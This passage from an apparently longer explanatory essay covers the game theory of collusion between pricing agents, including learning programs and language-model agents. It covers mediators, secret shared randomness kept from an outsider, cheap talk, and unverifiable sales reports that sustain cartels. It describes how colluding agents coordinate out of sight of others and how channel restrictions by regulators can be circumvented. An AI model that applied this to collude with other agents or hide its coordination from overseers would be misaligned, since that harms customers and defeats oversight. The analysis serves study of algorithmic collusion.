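Getting sellers to report honestly can be harder than getting them to obey. Suppose that only seller 1 sees demand, and that a seller that leaves its price alone while its rival raises gains customers and earns 1. If the service could observe demand itself, it would tell both sellers to raise in strong periods, and they would obey, since raising earns 3 and holding back earns 1. If it has to ask seller 1, the scheme fails. In weak periods seller 1 gains when its rival raises, so it will make whichever report leads the service to tell seller 2 "raise" more often. It reports weak periods honestly only if seller 2 hears "raise" at least as often in those periods as in strong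 ones. But then demand is strong at most 30 per cent of the time when seller 2 hears "raise", so seller 2 loses by obeying and neither seller ever raises. A pricing service with its own demand data can therefore support collusion that a service relying on its clients' reports cannot.

Every communication equilibrium is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium, because communication equilibrium only adds the requirement of honesty. A recommendation is itself a message, so the posteriors agents hold after receiving their recommendations always form a feasible distribution. Going from beliefs to actions is simple only when each agent's payoff depends on just the state and its own action. The Bayes correlated equilibria are then exactly what results when agents with feasible posteriors each take their best action. When agents affect one another's payoffs, their posteriors about demand don't fully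 determine their actions. For example, the sellers who all held a posterior of 2/3 raised their prices in only two of three cases.

### Two colluders against an outsider

Colluders may need to keep a secret from the agent they are exploiting, whereas in chicken the mediator had to keep one from the sellers themselves. Suppose two colluders and an outsider each pick 0 or 1 at the same time, and the colluders win if they both pick the same number and the outsider picks the other. The value of the game is the highest probability of winning that the colluders can guarantee against an outsider that knows their strategy but not their current choices.

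Suppose first that the colluders choose independently, picking 1 with probabilities a and b. They win with probability ab if the outsider picks 0, and with probability (1 − a)(1 − b) if it picks 1. The outsider will pick whichever action gives them the smaller probability of winning. The product of the two probabilities is a(1 − a) · b(1 − b), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The colluders reach this bound if each flips a fair coin, so the value of the game to them is 1/4.

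Suppose that in each round both colluders see the same fair random bit and the outsider does not. If they both play the bit, they always match, and they differ from the outsider half of the time whatever it picks. They therefore win 1/2 on average, twice the value of the game without the shared bit. They cannot do better, because an outsider that tosses a fair coin beats any matching pair half of the time.

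If the outsider also hears the bit, the colluders never win by following it, because the outsider can copy it. Once all three know the bit, the colluders are again choosing independently, so the earlier argument applies whether the bit is 0 or 1. The value is therefore 1/4 again, which the colluders get by ignoring the bit and each tossing their own coin.

If an eavesdropper hears the bit with probability h, colluders who follow the bit win (1 − h)/2. They would do better to stop using it only when h is above 1/2, because (1 − h)/2 is then less than the 1/4 they win without it.

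Noise in the channel has a similar effect. One colluder tosses the fair bit and sends it to the other, who receives it flipped with probability e, where e is at most 1/2. Whatever the outsider chooses, the sender picks the opposite with probability 1/2, and the receiver matches the sender with probability 1 − e. By following the bit, the colluders therefore win with probability (1 − e)/2, which falls from 1/2 for a perfect channel to 1/4 when e = 1/2 and the received bit carries no information.

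No cleverer use of the noisy bit beats this. Say the sender picks 1 with probability a + u after a 1 and a − u after a 0, and the receiver does so with probabilities b + v and b − v. The chance that both pick 1 is then ab + (1 − 2e)uv, and the chance that both pick 0 is (1 − a)(1 − b) + (1 − 2e)uv. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, neither uv nor the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b) can exceed

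$$K=\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}\;\le\;\tfrac14 .$$

The worse of the two chances is at most K + (1 − 2e)K = 2(1 − e)K, which is at most (1 − e)/2.

The value of 1/4 for independent play assumes that the outsider has learned the colluders' habits. Against a newcomer that tosses a coin, two colluders who always pick 1 win half of the time without sharing a secret, until the outsider notices. In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, each side can secure the same value whether or not it has to reveal its strategy first. This property fails for a team that cannot coordinate its random choices, and the lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) list that failure among the main drawbacks of modelling such a team. Among learning agents, a fixed habit can therefore look like coordination early on and stop working later.

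### Larger teams

The two-against-one game is a special case in the theory of teams whose members have identical payoffs and face one adversary. In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) introduced the solution for members who randomise independently, in which each member chooses its own probabilities to maximise the team's worst-case payoff. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) reports von Stengel and Koller's proof that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team.

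Some equilibria are much worse. If all three players in the two-against-one game pick 0, the colluders are certain to lose, and neither can help by switching alone because that would only break their match. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) uses games like this one to show that the ratio between a team's payoff from its best independent play and its payoff in the worst equilibrium can be infinite. The colluders could raise their chance of winning from 0 to 1/4 by agreeing, even in public, to each toss a coin, but they need secrecy to raise it to 1/2.

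Basilico and colleagues also worked out how much secrecy can help a team in general. In their worst case, n players (n − 1 of them teammates) each have m actions, and the team wins only if everyone, including the adversary, picks the same one. The team wins with probability 1/m^(n−1) if teammates choose independently and 1/m if they correlate their choices, so correlation multiplies the chance of winning by m^(n−2). With two actions and two teammates, this is the two-against-one game with the outsider's labels swapped. With two actions and five teammates, the probabilities are 1/32 for independent play and 1/2 for correlated play.

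The ratio is never larger than m^(n−2). Suppose one member plays its actions with the same frequencies as in the team's best correlated plan, and each of the others chooses with equal probability among the actions it uses in that plan. Each combination in the plan then still occurs with at least 1/m^(n−2) of its original probability.

Most games are far from this worst case. When Basilico and colleagues generated payoffs at random, the average ratio stayed close to 1 even with five players, and settled at about 1.15 in three-player games with many actions. In games built on Bertrand's model of price competition, however, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew. The random games therefore offer little reassurance when the colluders are sellers with many possible prices.

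A team member may also learn something during play that would help the others. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, compared teams that can talk before and during play, only before it, or never. In one of their examples, the team has a spy who sees the adversary's move but whose own moves don't affect the outcome. The team wins only if all the other members match the adversary's move. With two possible moves and two members besides the spy, the team always wins if the spy can report, wins half the time if the members can only agree on a random plan beforehand, and wins a quarter of the time if they can never talk.

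In random games, the average loss from not talking was again very small. But Celli and Gatti found that a team that can communicate throughout the game can compute its best strategy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows manageably with the size of the game. The other two cases are NP-hard, and no efficient general method is known for them. An open channel may therefore make good collusion easier to find as well as more profitable.

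### Replacing the mediator by conversation

Shutting down the pricing service will not achieve much if the sellers can produce its recommendations by talking among themselves. Whether they can do this depends mainly on how many sellers there are.

Two agents with ordinary cheap talk and no private facts cannot reach the payoff of 5.25 in chicken without a mediator. Both know everything that has passed between them, so after any conversation they choose independently, and their choices must form a Nash equilibrium. The two sellers can still use a conversation to take turns at cutting or to settle on one equilibrium. The pair in the two-against-one game can manage without a mediator because they need to keep the bit secret only from the outsider, so one can toss a coin and tell the other the result over a private line.

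Forges (1990) and Bárány (1992) showed that four or more agents can use private messages to reproduce any Nash equilibrium of a game with a mediator, without needing the mediator. In outline, every agent contributes some randomness, and the group jointly computes the recommendations so that each agent learns its own and nothing about the others'. The overall draw is random if even one agent contributes honestly, and there are enough honest agents to outvote a false message.

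Nash equilibrium allows threats that nobody would carry out, so later work used a stricter standard, sequential equilibrium, in which each agent's plan must be its best choice even after something unexpected has happened. Ben-Porath claimed in 2003 that three agents could reproduce these equilibria if they could punish a cheat, but his proof contained a serious error, and the corrected version needs four agents. Gerardi proved in 2004 that five agents suffice without any punishment. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) lowers that number to four.

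The same paper allows for coalitions, which matter here because a Nash equilibrium only rules out profitable deviations by one agent at a time. In one example, every player picks 0 or 1, and all earn 0 if at most one of them picks 1. If two or more pick 1, they earn 1 each and everyone else loses 1. All picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can gain by privately agreeing to pick 1, which makes the others lose. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k agents can profit from a joint deviation. Reproducing such an equilibrium through conversation requires more than 3k agents, because with 3k or fewer, some outcomes that a mediator can produce are impossible to reach by conversation alone.

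Other conditions change the threshold:

| Conditions for the conversation | Agents needed if one may cheat | Agents needed if k may cheat together |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive in fixed rounds | 4 | more than 3k |
| Fixed rounds, and the others can punish a cheat | 3 | more than 2k |
| Messages can suffer any delay | 5 | more than 4k |
| Any delay, and the others can punish a cheat | 4 | more than 3k |
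| Cryptography and limited computing power | 2 | more than k |

The results in the rows with punishment hold for Nash equilibria, and it is still unknown whether they extend to sequential equilibria. Delays make the task harder because an agent that hears nothing cannot tell whether the sender kept silent or the message is late. The result in the last row, from *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), reproduces the mediator only approximately and assumes an infrastructure for verifying public keys. It may be the most relevant result for software agents because they can use encryption easily. It also removes the obstacle that kept the two sellers below 5.25.

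*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007), one of the works behind these limits, drops the assumption in earlier proofs that agents get a signal when the talking is over. Real agents often get no such signal. The results compare the full range of outcomes, but in particular games a mediator may add little even for a small group. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) shows that when two or more informed senders advise a receiver, a mediator can never make the receiver and all the senders simultaneously better off than a long conversation could.

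The effect of restricting channels depends on the number of sellers. Closing the service removes outcomes in a two-seller market whose agents cannot encrypt, but may remove none in a market with four sellers that can write to one another privately. Making all messages public removes outcomes in both markets if the agents cannot encrypt, because agents that have all read the same messages choose independently afterwards. These theorems show only that a suitable conversation exists, and agents that learn by trial and error would still have to find it.

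### Irrational probabilities

In the conversations of Forges, Bárány and Gerardi, the agents draw a random number from a finite list and look up the matching recommendations, so each combination of actions has a rational probability, a fraction of whole numbers. These conversations therefore cannot produce a correlated equilibrium that requires a probability of √2/2. Gerardi got around this by randomising over several equilibria with rational probabilities, but the agents then learn which equilibrium they are playing, and their expected payoffs depend on which one it is.

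Wang claims to close the gap for games with five or more players. The procedure splits the irrational equilibrium into rational pieces, which need not be equilibria, and hides from the players which piece is in use. A finite number of rounds of talk then produces any correlated equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium. In games with private information, it produces any communication equilibrium as the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium. The single-author preprint describes the procedure at length but argues only briefly that no player gains by departing from it. The procedure also requires players to exchange exact real numbers, which no finite message can hold.

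The result adds very little to what colluding programs could achieve. If all payoffs are rational, any correlated equilibrium with irrational probabilities has others with rational probabilities arbitrarily close to it. Irrational numbers also appear in simple team games, but in an example from Basilico and colleagues they appear because the team has no channel. If the two-against-one game is changed so that matching on 0 wins 2 and matching on 1 wins 1, colluders who choose independently should each pick 1 with probability 2 − √2, about 0.59, for a value of about 0.34. With a shared secret draw, they both pick 1 two-thirds of the time and both pick 0 otherwise, for a value of 2/3.

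## When agents learn to send and believe messages

Agents that learn to communicate by trial and error start without a common language or a reason to trust the messages they receive. Their messages are also cheap talk, so a seller can send any message, whatever it knows or plans.

### Babbling

If seller 2 ignores everything seller 1 writes, seller 1 loses nothing by writing at random, and seller 2 is right to ignore random messages. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has one, because messages do not directly affect payoffs. Adding random messages that nobody acts on to any equilibrium of the game without a channel gives no agent a reason to change its behavior.

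Agents with identical interests can babble too. In the earlier example with two equally likely states, a two-valued signal doubled both agents' payoffs, but ignoring the signal is still an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán adds that a code with the two signals swapped works just as well. Two pairs of programs that learned separately may therefore learn codes that fail when a member of one pair is matched with a member of the other.

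When interests conflict, babbling may be the only equilibrium. Suppose seller 1 knows demand and always wants seller 2 to charge the high price. If seller 2 raised its price on hearing "strong", seller 1 would write "strong" in every period, so the word would carry no information.

### How much a biased sender can say

Sellers' interests usually conflict only in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this case. In the standard example, demand θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Seller 1 observes θ and sends a message, and seller 2 then sets a price y. Seller 2's loss is (y − θ)², so its ideal price is θ. Seller 1's loss is (y − θ − b)², so it wants seller 2 to charge θ + b. The bias b is positive because seller 1 gains customers when its rival charges more.

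In equilibrium, seller 1 reports only which of a finite number of intervals contains θ, and seller 2 charges the midpoint of that interval. Consider a border c between an interval of length ℓ and the next one up, of length ℓ′. At the border seller 1 must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal price c + b has to lie halfway between the two midpoints, c − ℓ/2 and c + ℓ′/2. This gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length ℓ₁, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b. The total must be 1 and ℓ₁ must be positive, which requires

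$$2N(N-1)\,b \;<\; 1.$$

Lecture slides from Columbia University state the general theorem, that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals up to some maximum. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem itself is correct.)

| Bias b | Most intervals | Cuts | Seller 2's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
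| 0.25 | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 |

At b = 0.1, seller 1 in effect says "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and seller 2 charges 0.15 or 0.65. When demand is exactly 0.3, seller 1's ideal price is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. Two messages fit into one bit, so capping the channel at one bit doesn't affect this pair. At b = 0.05, the same cap would leave two intervals instead of three and raise seller 2's loss from 0.016 to 0.023. Seller 1's average loss always exceeds seller 2's by b², so on average both prefer the more informative equilibrium.

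The bound applies to equilibria of a single exchange over a reliable channel. Agents can exceed it if the channel is noisy, if they talk repeatedly, or if their learning never settles on an equilibrium, though Garrido-Merchán calls it a hard limit for any architecture.

### Noise can make talk more informative

When b = 0.25, messages sent over a reliable channel carry no information. But if seller 1 can either write "high" or stay silent, and one message in ten is lost, there is an equilibrium in which seller 1 writes "high" whenever demand is above 1/6. When seller 2 receives "high", it charges 7/12, the midpoint of the interval from 1/6 to 1. When it receives nothing, it charges 1/4, because silence can mean either low demand or a lost message. At a demand of 1/6, seller 1's ideal price is 5/12, exactly halfway between these two prices.

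If messages always arrived, seller 2 would respond to silence with 1/12, the midpoint of the lower interval. Seller 1 would then prefer to write "high" at any demand above 1/12. Once seller 2 allowed for that, the cut would halve again, and so on until the lower interval disappeared. Lost messages prevent this because they make silence less damaging to seller 1. Seller 2's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.0625.

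In *Noisy Talk* (2007), Blume, Board and Kawamura studied a model in which the receiver sometimes gets a message drawn at random instead of the one the sender chose. They showed that, with quadratic losses and a uniform state, a small enough amount of this noise can raise welfare at almost every level of bias. They also found that at the best noise level their equilibria do as well as any communication device could. Losing messages often can also help. In a small example from a web note, *example where imperfect message* (2007), a carrier pigeon that fails to arrive half the time raises the sender's expected payoff from 1 to 1.5 and the receiver's from 2 to 2.25.

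Noise hurt the colluders in the two-against-one game because they wanted exactly the same thing. When sellers' interests partly conflict, a regulator who adds noise to their channel may make their communication more informative. The sellers would still have to find this better equilibrium, because babbling, in which messages carry no information and are ignored, is still an equilibrium with noise.

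### Promises to cooperate

Sellers can also tell each other what they intend to do. Suppose two sellers each choose A or B. They earn 5 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose B earns 3 and the other earns 0. This is a Stag Hunt, a game in which both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria, but both sellers are better off choosing A together. Promising to choose A seems like the obvious way to reach the better equilibrium.

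Robert Aumann objected that such a promise is no evidence of what the seller intends. Even a seller that intends to choose B wants the other to choose A, because it then earns 3 instead of 1. It would therefore promise to choose A whatever it intended.

One reply is that the objection assumes the sender has decided what to do before it writes. If the sender is still undecided and expects to be believed, it does best by keeping its word, since playing A then earns it 5 and playing B earns it 3. Game theorists call such a promise self-committing. Aumann's point is that the promise is not also self-signalling, which would require the sender to want it believed only when it is true.

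Another reply is that the sellers may not need the promise much. If a seller thinks the other will choose A with probability q, A earns 5q on average and B earns 1 + 2q, so A is better whenever q is above 1/3. A seller with no idea what the other will do would choose A anyway. If choosing B against A earned 4.5 instead of 3, q would have to exceed 2/3. The sellers would then need the promise more, and the objection would matter more.

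Neither reply helps if two sellers with the original profits of 15, 10, 5 and 0 meet only once, because each earns more by breaking the promise, whatever the other does.

### Talking repeatedly

If the truth eventually comes out, the receiver can sustain complete honesty by threatening to ignore the sender permanently after a lie, which would return them to babbling. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that this threat is credible, because after a lie both sides would rather reconcile than babble. They prove that if the two can renegotiate, the receiver cannot get close to its best payoff. In Crawford and Sobel's example, the sender can still be truthful, but the receiver has to choose a compromise between the two ideal actions. A program with a fixed punishment rule that ignores offers to renegotiate might sustain more honesty than people would.

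Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, shows that a receiver that never learns the truth can still discipline a sender by counting its messages. Take the prior of 0.3 for strong demand, and a seller 1 that always wants seller 2's price to be high. Over a long block of periods, seller 2 accepts "strong" up to a quota of 60 per cent and treats any further "strong" as "weak". Seller 1 cares only about how many high prices it gets, so it gains nothing by moving its "strong" messages to different periods. It may as well send one in every strong period and use up the rest in weak ones. This is the exaggerating rule from the persuasion example, which seller 1 can now sustain without being able to commit to it. (Jain's definition of equilibrium allows arbitrarily small gains from deviating.)

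### How learning programs find a language

A reinforcement learner's messages affect its reward only if they change what the receiver does. While the receiver ignores the channel, every message brings the same reward, so the sender has no reason to prefer one. While the messages are random, the receiver has nothing to learn from them. Learning can stall in this state, which is called babbling. Garrido-Merchán points out that a training run that ends with an unused channel has converged correctly to one of the game's equilibria, and that a larger channel would not help. Some researchers therefore reward the sender for messages that change the receiver's behaviour. This makes escape from babbling more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the reward is zero for every message if the receiver ignores them all.

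A receiver that learns can also make the sender more persuasive. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024), the receiver uses past experience to choose its response to each message before the sender chooses its current rule for sending messages. Announcing that rule in advance would therefore not change the receiver's response. This makes cheap talk, where the sender cannot commit to a rule, equivalent to Bayesian persuasion, where it can. A rival seller that cannot commit to a rule may therefore do as well as one that can.

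Researchers need two measurements to tell whether a language has emerged, positive signalling and positive listening. Garrido-Merchán credits both to Lowe and colleagues. Positive signalling means the messages depend on the sender's private information. It can be measured by mutual information, the number of bits by which the message reduces uncertainty about the state. With a prior of 0.3, honest messages about demand carry 0.88 bits, the exaggerating rule 0.28 and babbling none. Positive listening means the messages change the receiver's action. Researchers can test for it by swapping the message while holding everything else fixed. Higher payoffs alone are not evidence of either, because the agents may have coordinated in some other way.

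### A learning sender in Crawford and Sobel's model

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, make the sender a Q-learner. In their simulations, demand takes one of 21 values and the sender has 21 messages. The receiver, which does not learn, knows how often the sender currently uses each message at each level of demand, and responds with the average demand that the message implies.

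When the sender has no bias, babbling does not last. Suppose that by chance the sender uses message 7 slightly more often when demand is 0.3. The receiver then answers message 7 with a price slightly closer to 0.3. This raises the sender's reward for using the message at 0.3 and lowers the reward for using it at 0.8, so the sender learns to use it more at 0.3 and less at 0.8, and the receiver's price moves even closer to 0.3. In 1,000 runs that began from babbling, the final language captured between 98 and 99.5 per cent of the gain available from full information. The theoretical minimum for a stable outcome with this number of states is also 98 per cent.

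No run reached 100 per cent, even among those that began with full honesty. The sender keeps trying random messages, so the receiver treats each one with some caution and stays closer to the average. The sender then does better by exaggerating, and ends up using the same messages for the most extreme levels of demand. When the researchers reduced the random experimentation very slowly, the program nearly always reached full honesty.

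Calvano and colleagues prove that no Crawford–Sobel equilibrium is stable under this kind of learning when the bias, b, is above 0.025. In simulations at b = 0.1 and 0.2, the language kept changing. The sender used the same message for all the highest levels of demand. At each level below those, it kept switching to the message for a higher level, until the message for the lowest level fell out of use. The receiver then treated that message as uninformative, the sender began using it for levels near the middle, and the cycle repeated. At any moment, though, the messages below the top group almost fully revealed the level of demand. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium, which at b = 0.1 in the continuous model captures 63 per cent of the possible gain.

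This contradicts the claim that no architecture can exceed the bound. It also weakens the conclusion about the one-bit cap at b = 0.1, because these learners use more than two messages and might lose something if restricted to two. The result depends heavily on the receiver, which keeps up with every change in the language. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower receiver would learn less and that talk might even collapse into babbling. They also cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides learned and still exchanged substantial information.

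### Cheap talk between language models

Language models already share a language, so the question is how messages change their behavior. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of identical models play 19,200 ten-round games, half with messages. They used four small open-weight models (versions of Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters) and six descriptions of the situation, such as business or international relations. In the games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence before every round and read the other's before acting.

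The four games arrange the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 differently, but in each one both agents earn more when both choose A than when both choose B. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as the two sellers' pricing game, and Snowdrift has the same structure as chicken. The Stag Hunt is identical to the one above. In Harmony, A is the best choice whatever the other agent does.

| Game | Fall in switching (points) | Both chose A, without and with messages | Payoff per round, without and with messages |
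|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 45.8 | 42% → 72% | 2.34 → 2.74 |
| Snowdrift | 51.6 | 48% → 75% | 2.25 → 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 38.7 | 56% → 83% | 3.38 → 4.37 |
| Harmony | 43.5 | 58% → 83% | 3.40 → 4.43 |

The main outcome measure was switching, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its action from the previous round. Messages cut switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent on average. It fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and rose significantly in five.

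These averages need care because much of the effect comes from messages stopping Qwen and Granite from alternating between A and B. Without messages, over 80 per cent of their agents switched after every round, even in Harmony, where B is never the better choice. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages raised the share of A by 47 points for Qwen, 27 for Granite, 11 for Gemma and 9 for Falcon.

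In the Stag Hunt, Gemma and Falcon chose A about 90 per cent of the time without messages, and adding messages made no significant difference. This fits the calculation that A is the better choice even for an agent with no idea what the other will do. The experiment is therefore a weak test of Aumann's objection.

To separate the content of a message from the mere presence of text, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from games with messages and changed only the text shown just before the action. The substitute was a few trivial facts, such as that the sky is blue, which they labelled either as unrelated text or as the partner's message. They then calculated how much each text reduced the expected switching, in percentage points, compared with showing no text:

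| Text before the action | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Trivial facts, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Trivial facts, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The real message clearly beat both substitutes only for Qwen. For Falcon, trivial facts worked about as well as the partner's words when they were not attributed to the partner. For Gemma and Granite, the real message beat trivial facts attributed to the partner by 6 and 10 points respectively, but mainly because those facts made the models' choices less steady. Granite's large improvement in live play must come mostly from something other than the latest message. Lorè and colleagues suggest earlier messages, the agent's own statements and the accumulated history.

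The replays measure a form of listening, but they cannot measure signalling because the agents have no private facts to report. Unlike the market experiments with a chat channel, these games also have no customers who lose when both agents choose A.

Another replay paired the partner's last action with one of two standard messages, one saying that the partner would seek the mutually beneficial outcome and the other that it would put its own score first. In all four models, the effect of the message depended on the action. For Gemma, the selfish message raised expected switching by 12 points compared with the cooperative one if the partner had just chosen A, and lowered it by 24 points if the partner had just chosen B. A conflict between the message and the partner's last action may make the model more likely to switch, but the experiment does not establish this.

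## How messages help colluders catch cheating

Sellers that see each other's prices can punish a price cut as soon as it happens. But industrial sellers often negotiate with each customer in private. A seller that sees neither its rivals' prices nor their sales cannot tell whether a month of low sales came from a rival's secret price cut or from weak demand. The economist George Stigler modelled this problem in 1964.

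Suppose a seller has a bad month 30 per cent of the time when both sellers keep to the agreed price, and 50 per cent of the time when its rival secretly undercuts. If the seller thinks its rival undercuts in one month out of ten, a bad month raises the probability that the rival has undercut to only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.27), or 16 per cent. Starting a price war after every bad month would therefore mostly punish a rival that had kept to the agreed price, but if the seller never started one, the rival could undercut without being punished. The rival also doesn't know that the seller had a bad month, so it may not understand why a price war has begun.

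Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed in *On Communication and Collusion* (2016) that sales reports can solve this problem for two similar sellers whose sales are log-normally distributed, even though nobody can verify the reports. Their *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (2019) extended the result to any finite number of agents and actions, and to much more general signals.

### Why a cheat cannot guess the right report

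The simplest example in the 2019 paper also works for the two sellers with profits of 15, 10, 5 and 0. Each seller now sees only whether its own sales were good or bad, with these probabilities:

| | Both good | Only seller 1 good | Only seller 2 good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge high | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| At least one charges low | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each seller has a good month half of the time whatever anyone charges, so its own sales carry no information about the other's price. (Taken literally, this means that the sellers cannot observe their own profits either. Awaya and Krishna chose such numbers for simplicity and note that the examples can do without this feature.)

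Without messages, nothing seller 1 does today affects what seller 2 sees, so seller 1's actions cannot affect what seller 2 does later. Undercutting earns 5 more in every period and never leads to punishment, so both sellers charge the low price and earn 5, however patient they are.

Suppose now that both sellers report their sales simultaneously at the end of each period. They charge the high price as long as all past reports have matched, and switch permanently to the low price after the first mismatch. A seller that has charged the high price knows that its rival's sales match its own 98 per cent of the time. An honest report therefore carries a 2 per cent risk of a price war, compared with 98 per cent for a lie.

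A seller that has undercut no longer knows what its rival will report. Its own sales are now unrelated to the rival's, so any report it makes will match only half of the time. Let W be the total value of continued collusion, over and above earning 5 in every period. Collusion earns an extra 5 now and survives to the next period with probability 0.98, so W = 5 + 0.98δW, or 5/(1 − 0.98δ). Undercutting earns 5 more now but raises the risk of a price war by 48 percentage points. The high price holds when

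$$5\;\le\;0.48\,\delta\,W \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1.46}\;\approx\;0.685.$$

When the sellers could see each other's prices, a patience of δ = 0.5 was enough for them to collude. They now need more patience because they catch a cheat only half the time. At δ = 0.8, they earn an average of 9.63 per period, out of a possible 10.

The reports work without verification because the sellers only compare one with the other. From the two sales figures together, they can tell whether their sales still rise and fall together, which they couldn't tell from either figure alone. They can't tell who cheated, but they don't need to, since the price war hurts both.

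### When sales move together

This scheme works only if the sellers' sales are more closely correlated when both collude than when one cheats. In the 2016 model, this happens because customers' search costs vary at random. Intuitively, if both prices are the same, a busy month is busy for both sellers, but if one price is lower, the split of sales also depends on how many customers compare prices.

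Reports don't help if the correlation is reversed, so that sales match closely only when both sellers charge the low price and are unrelated otherwise. A seller can then undercut, toss a coin and report the result. Its reports will be as unrelated to the rival's sales as honest reports would have been, so the rival can't use them to detect the undercutting.

The matching rule also punishes sellers for honest mismatches. With a 2 per cent error rate, raising the sellers' patience, δ, from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the average profit from 9.63 to 8.62, because more patient sellers give more weight to the distant future, when an honest mismatch will probably have ended the collusion. The rule can also fail when sales have more than two levels. If medium sales are rare, a seller with medium sales may gain by reporting low sales, which its rival is more likely to report.

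Awaya and Krishna therefore replace the rule with a score. In an example where sales can be low, medium or high, collusion nearly always continues when the two sellers' reports match, continues about three times in four when they are one level apart, and ends when one seller reports low sales and the other reports high. Under such a score, a seller does best to report honestly as long as higher sales of its own lead it to expect higher sales for its rival.

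### A limit on collusion without reports

To show that reports are necessary, Awaya and Krishna had to limit what agents can earn without them. They use a looser version of coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents decide whether to follow their recommendations before seeing them. In an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by committing to one fixed action instead. Any average payoffs that agents can sustain in the repeated game without messages must also be the payoffs of some ε-coarse correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, with

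$$\varepsilon \;=\; 2M\eta\,\frac{\delta^2}{1-\delta}.$$

M is the largest payoff in absolute value. The number η measures how well the agents can monitor each other. It is the largest change one agent can cause, by changing its action, in the probability of anything the others observe.

In the proof, an agent switches permanently to one action, such as always charging the low price. Its rivals can punish it only if what they see changes, and after t periods the switch has changed the probability of anything they might have seen by at most tη. The total discounted punishment is therefore at most ε. If the agent would gain more than ε by switching against rivals that never react, the original arrangement cannot be an equilibrium.

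In the worked example, two agents earn 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. If only one cheats, it earns 3 and the other gets −1. The discount factor is 0.8 and η is 0.02. Without messages, the agents can earn at most 0.768 each if their payoffs are equal. With reports that disagree 2 per cent of the time under cooperation, each agent earns 1.887 under the score rule. A cheating agent's best option is to report medium sales, but this still raises its risk of ending the cooperation from 1.5 per cent to about 17 per cent.

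In price competition, the limit on what sellers can gain without communicating can be very low. Awaya and Krishna consider two sellers, each of which loses two units of sales when it raises its own price by 1 and gains one unit when the other raises its price by 1. With poor monitoring, the 2016 method puts the limit at 44 per cent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. The 2019 method lowers it to about 1 per cent.

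The limit weakens quickly as patience grows. If δ were 0.95 in the worked example, the formula would allow payoffs of up to 4.3. Full cooperation yields only 2, so the limit would rule out nothing. At that δ, the limit would matter only if η were below about 0.009.

### Patience and the speed of repricing

Earlier work had shown that reports are enough for collusion, but not that they are necessary. As Awaya and Krishna recount, in 1998 Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved versions of the folk theorem for private monitoring with messages. The folk theorem states that sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Both papers' conditions for detecting cheats require at least three agents. Takuo Sugaya later proved, under very general conditions, a folk theorem for private monitoring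 without messages, so agents with almost unlimited patience may not need reports.

Frequent repricing does not always let agents collude without messages. A program that reprices every minute barely discounts the next period, but a minute of sales also reveals much less than a month of sales. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) models this with signals that arrive at random moments while the agents change their actions more and more often. In one example, each agent receives signals at the same rate whatever anyone does, but the two agents' signals disagree ten times as often when someone defects. Constant defection is the only equilibrium without messages, but agents that exchange messages and can react almost instantly can get at least 89 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. In a variant where defection slightly raises the rate of signals,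 agents that hold each action for a hundredth of a time unit still cannot cooperate without messages.

Reports matter much less when the agents already see the same things. Awaya and Krishna note that if agents observe each other's actions exactly, public messages don't change which payoffs the agents can sustain at any given level of patience. The same is true if the agents all see the same noisy signal and use strategies based on public information. Both results assume that the agents can see a common random number. Two online shops that can see each other's posted prices are close to the first case.

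### Sales reports in real cartels

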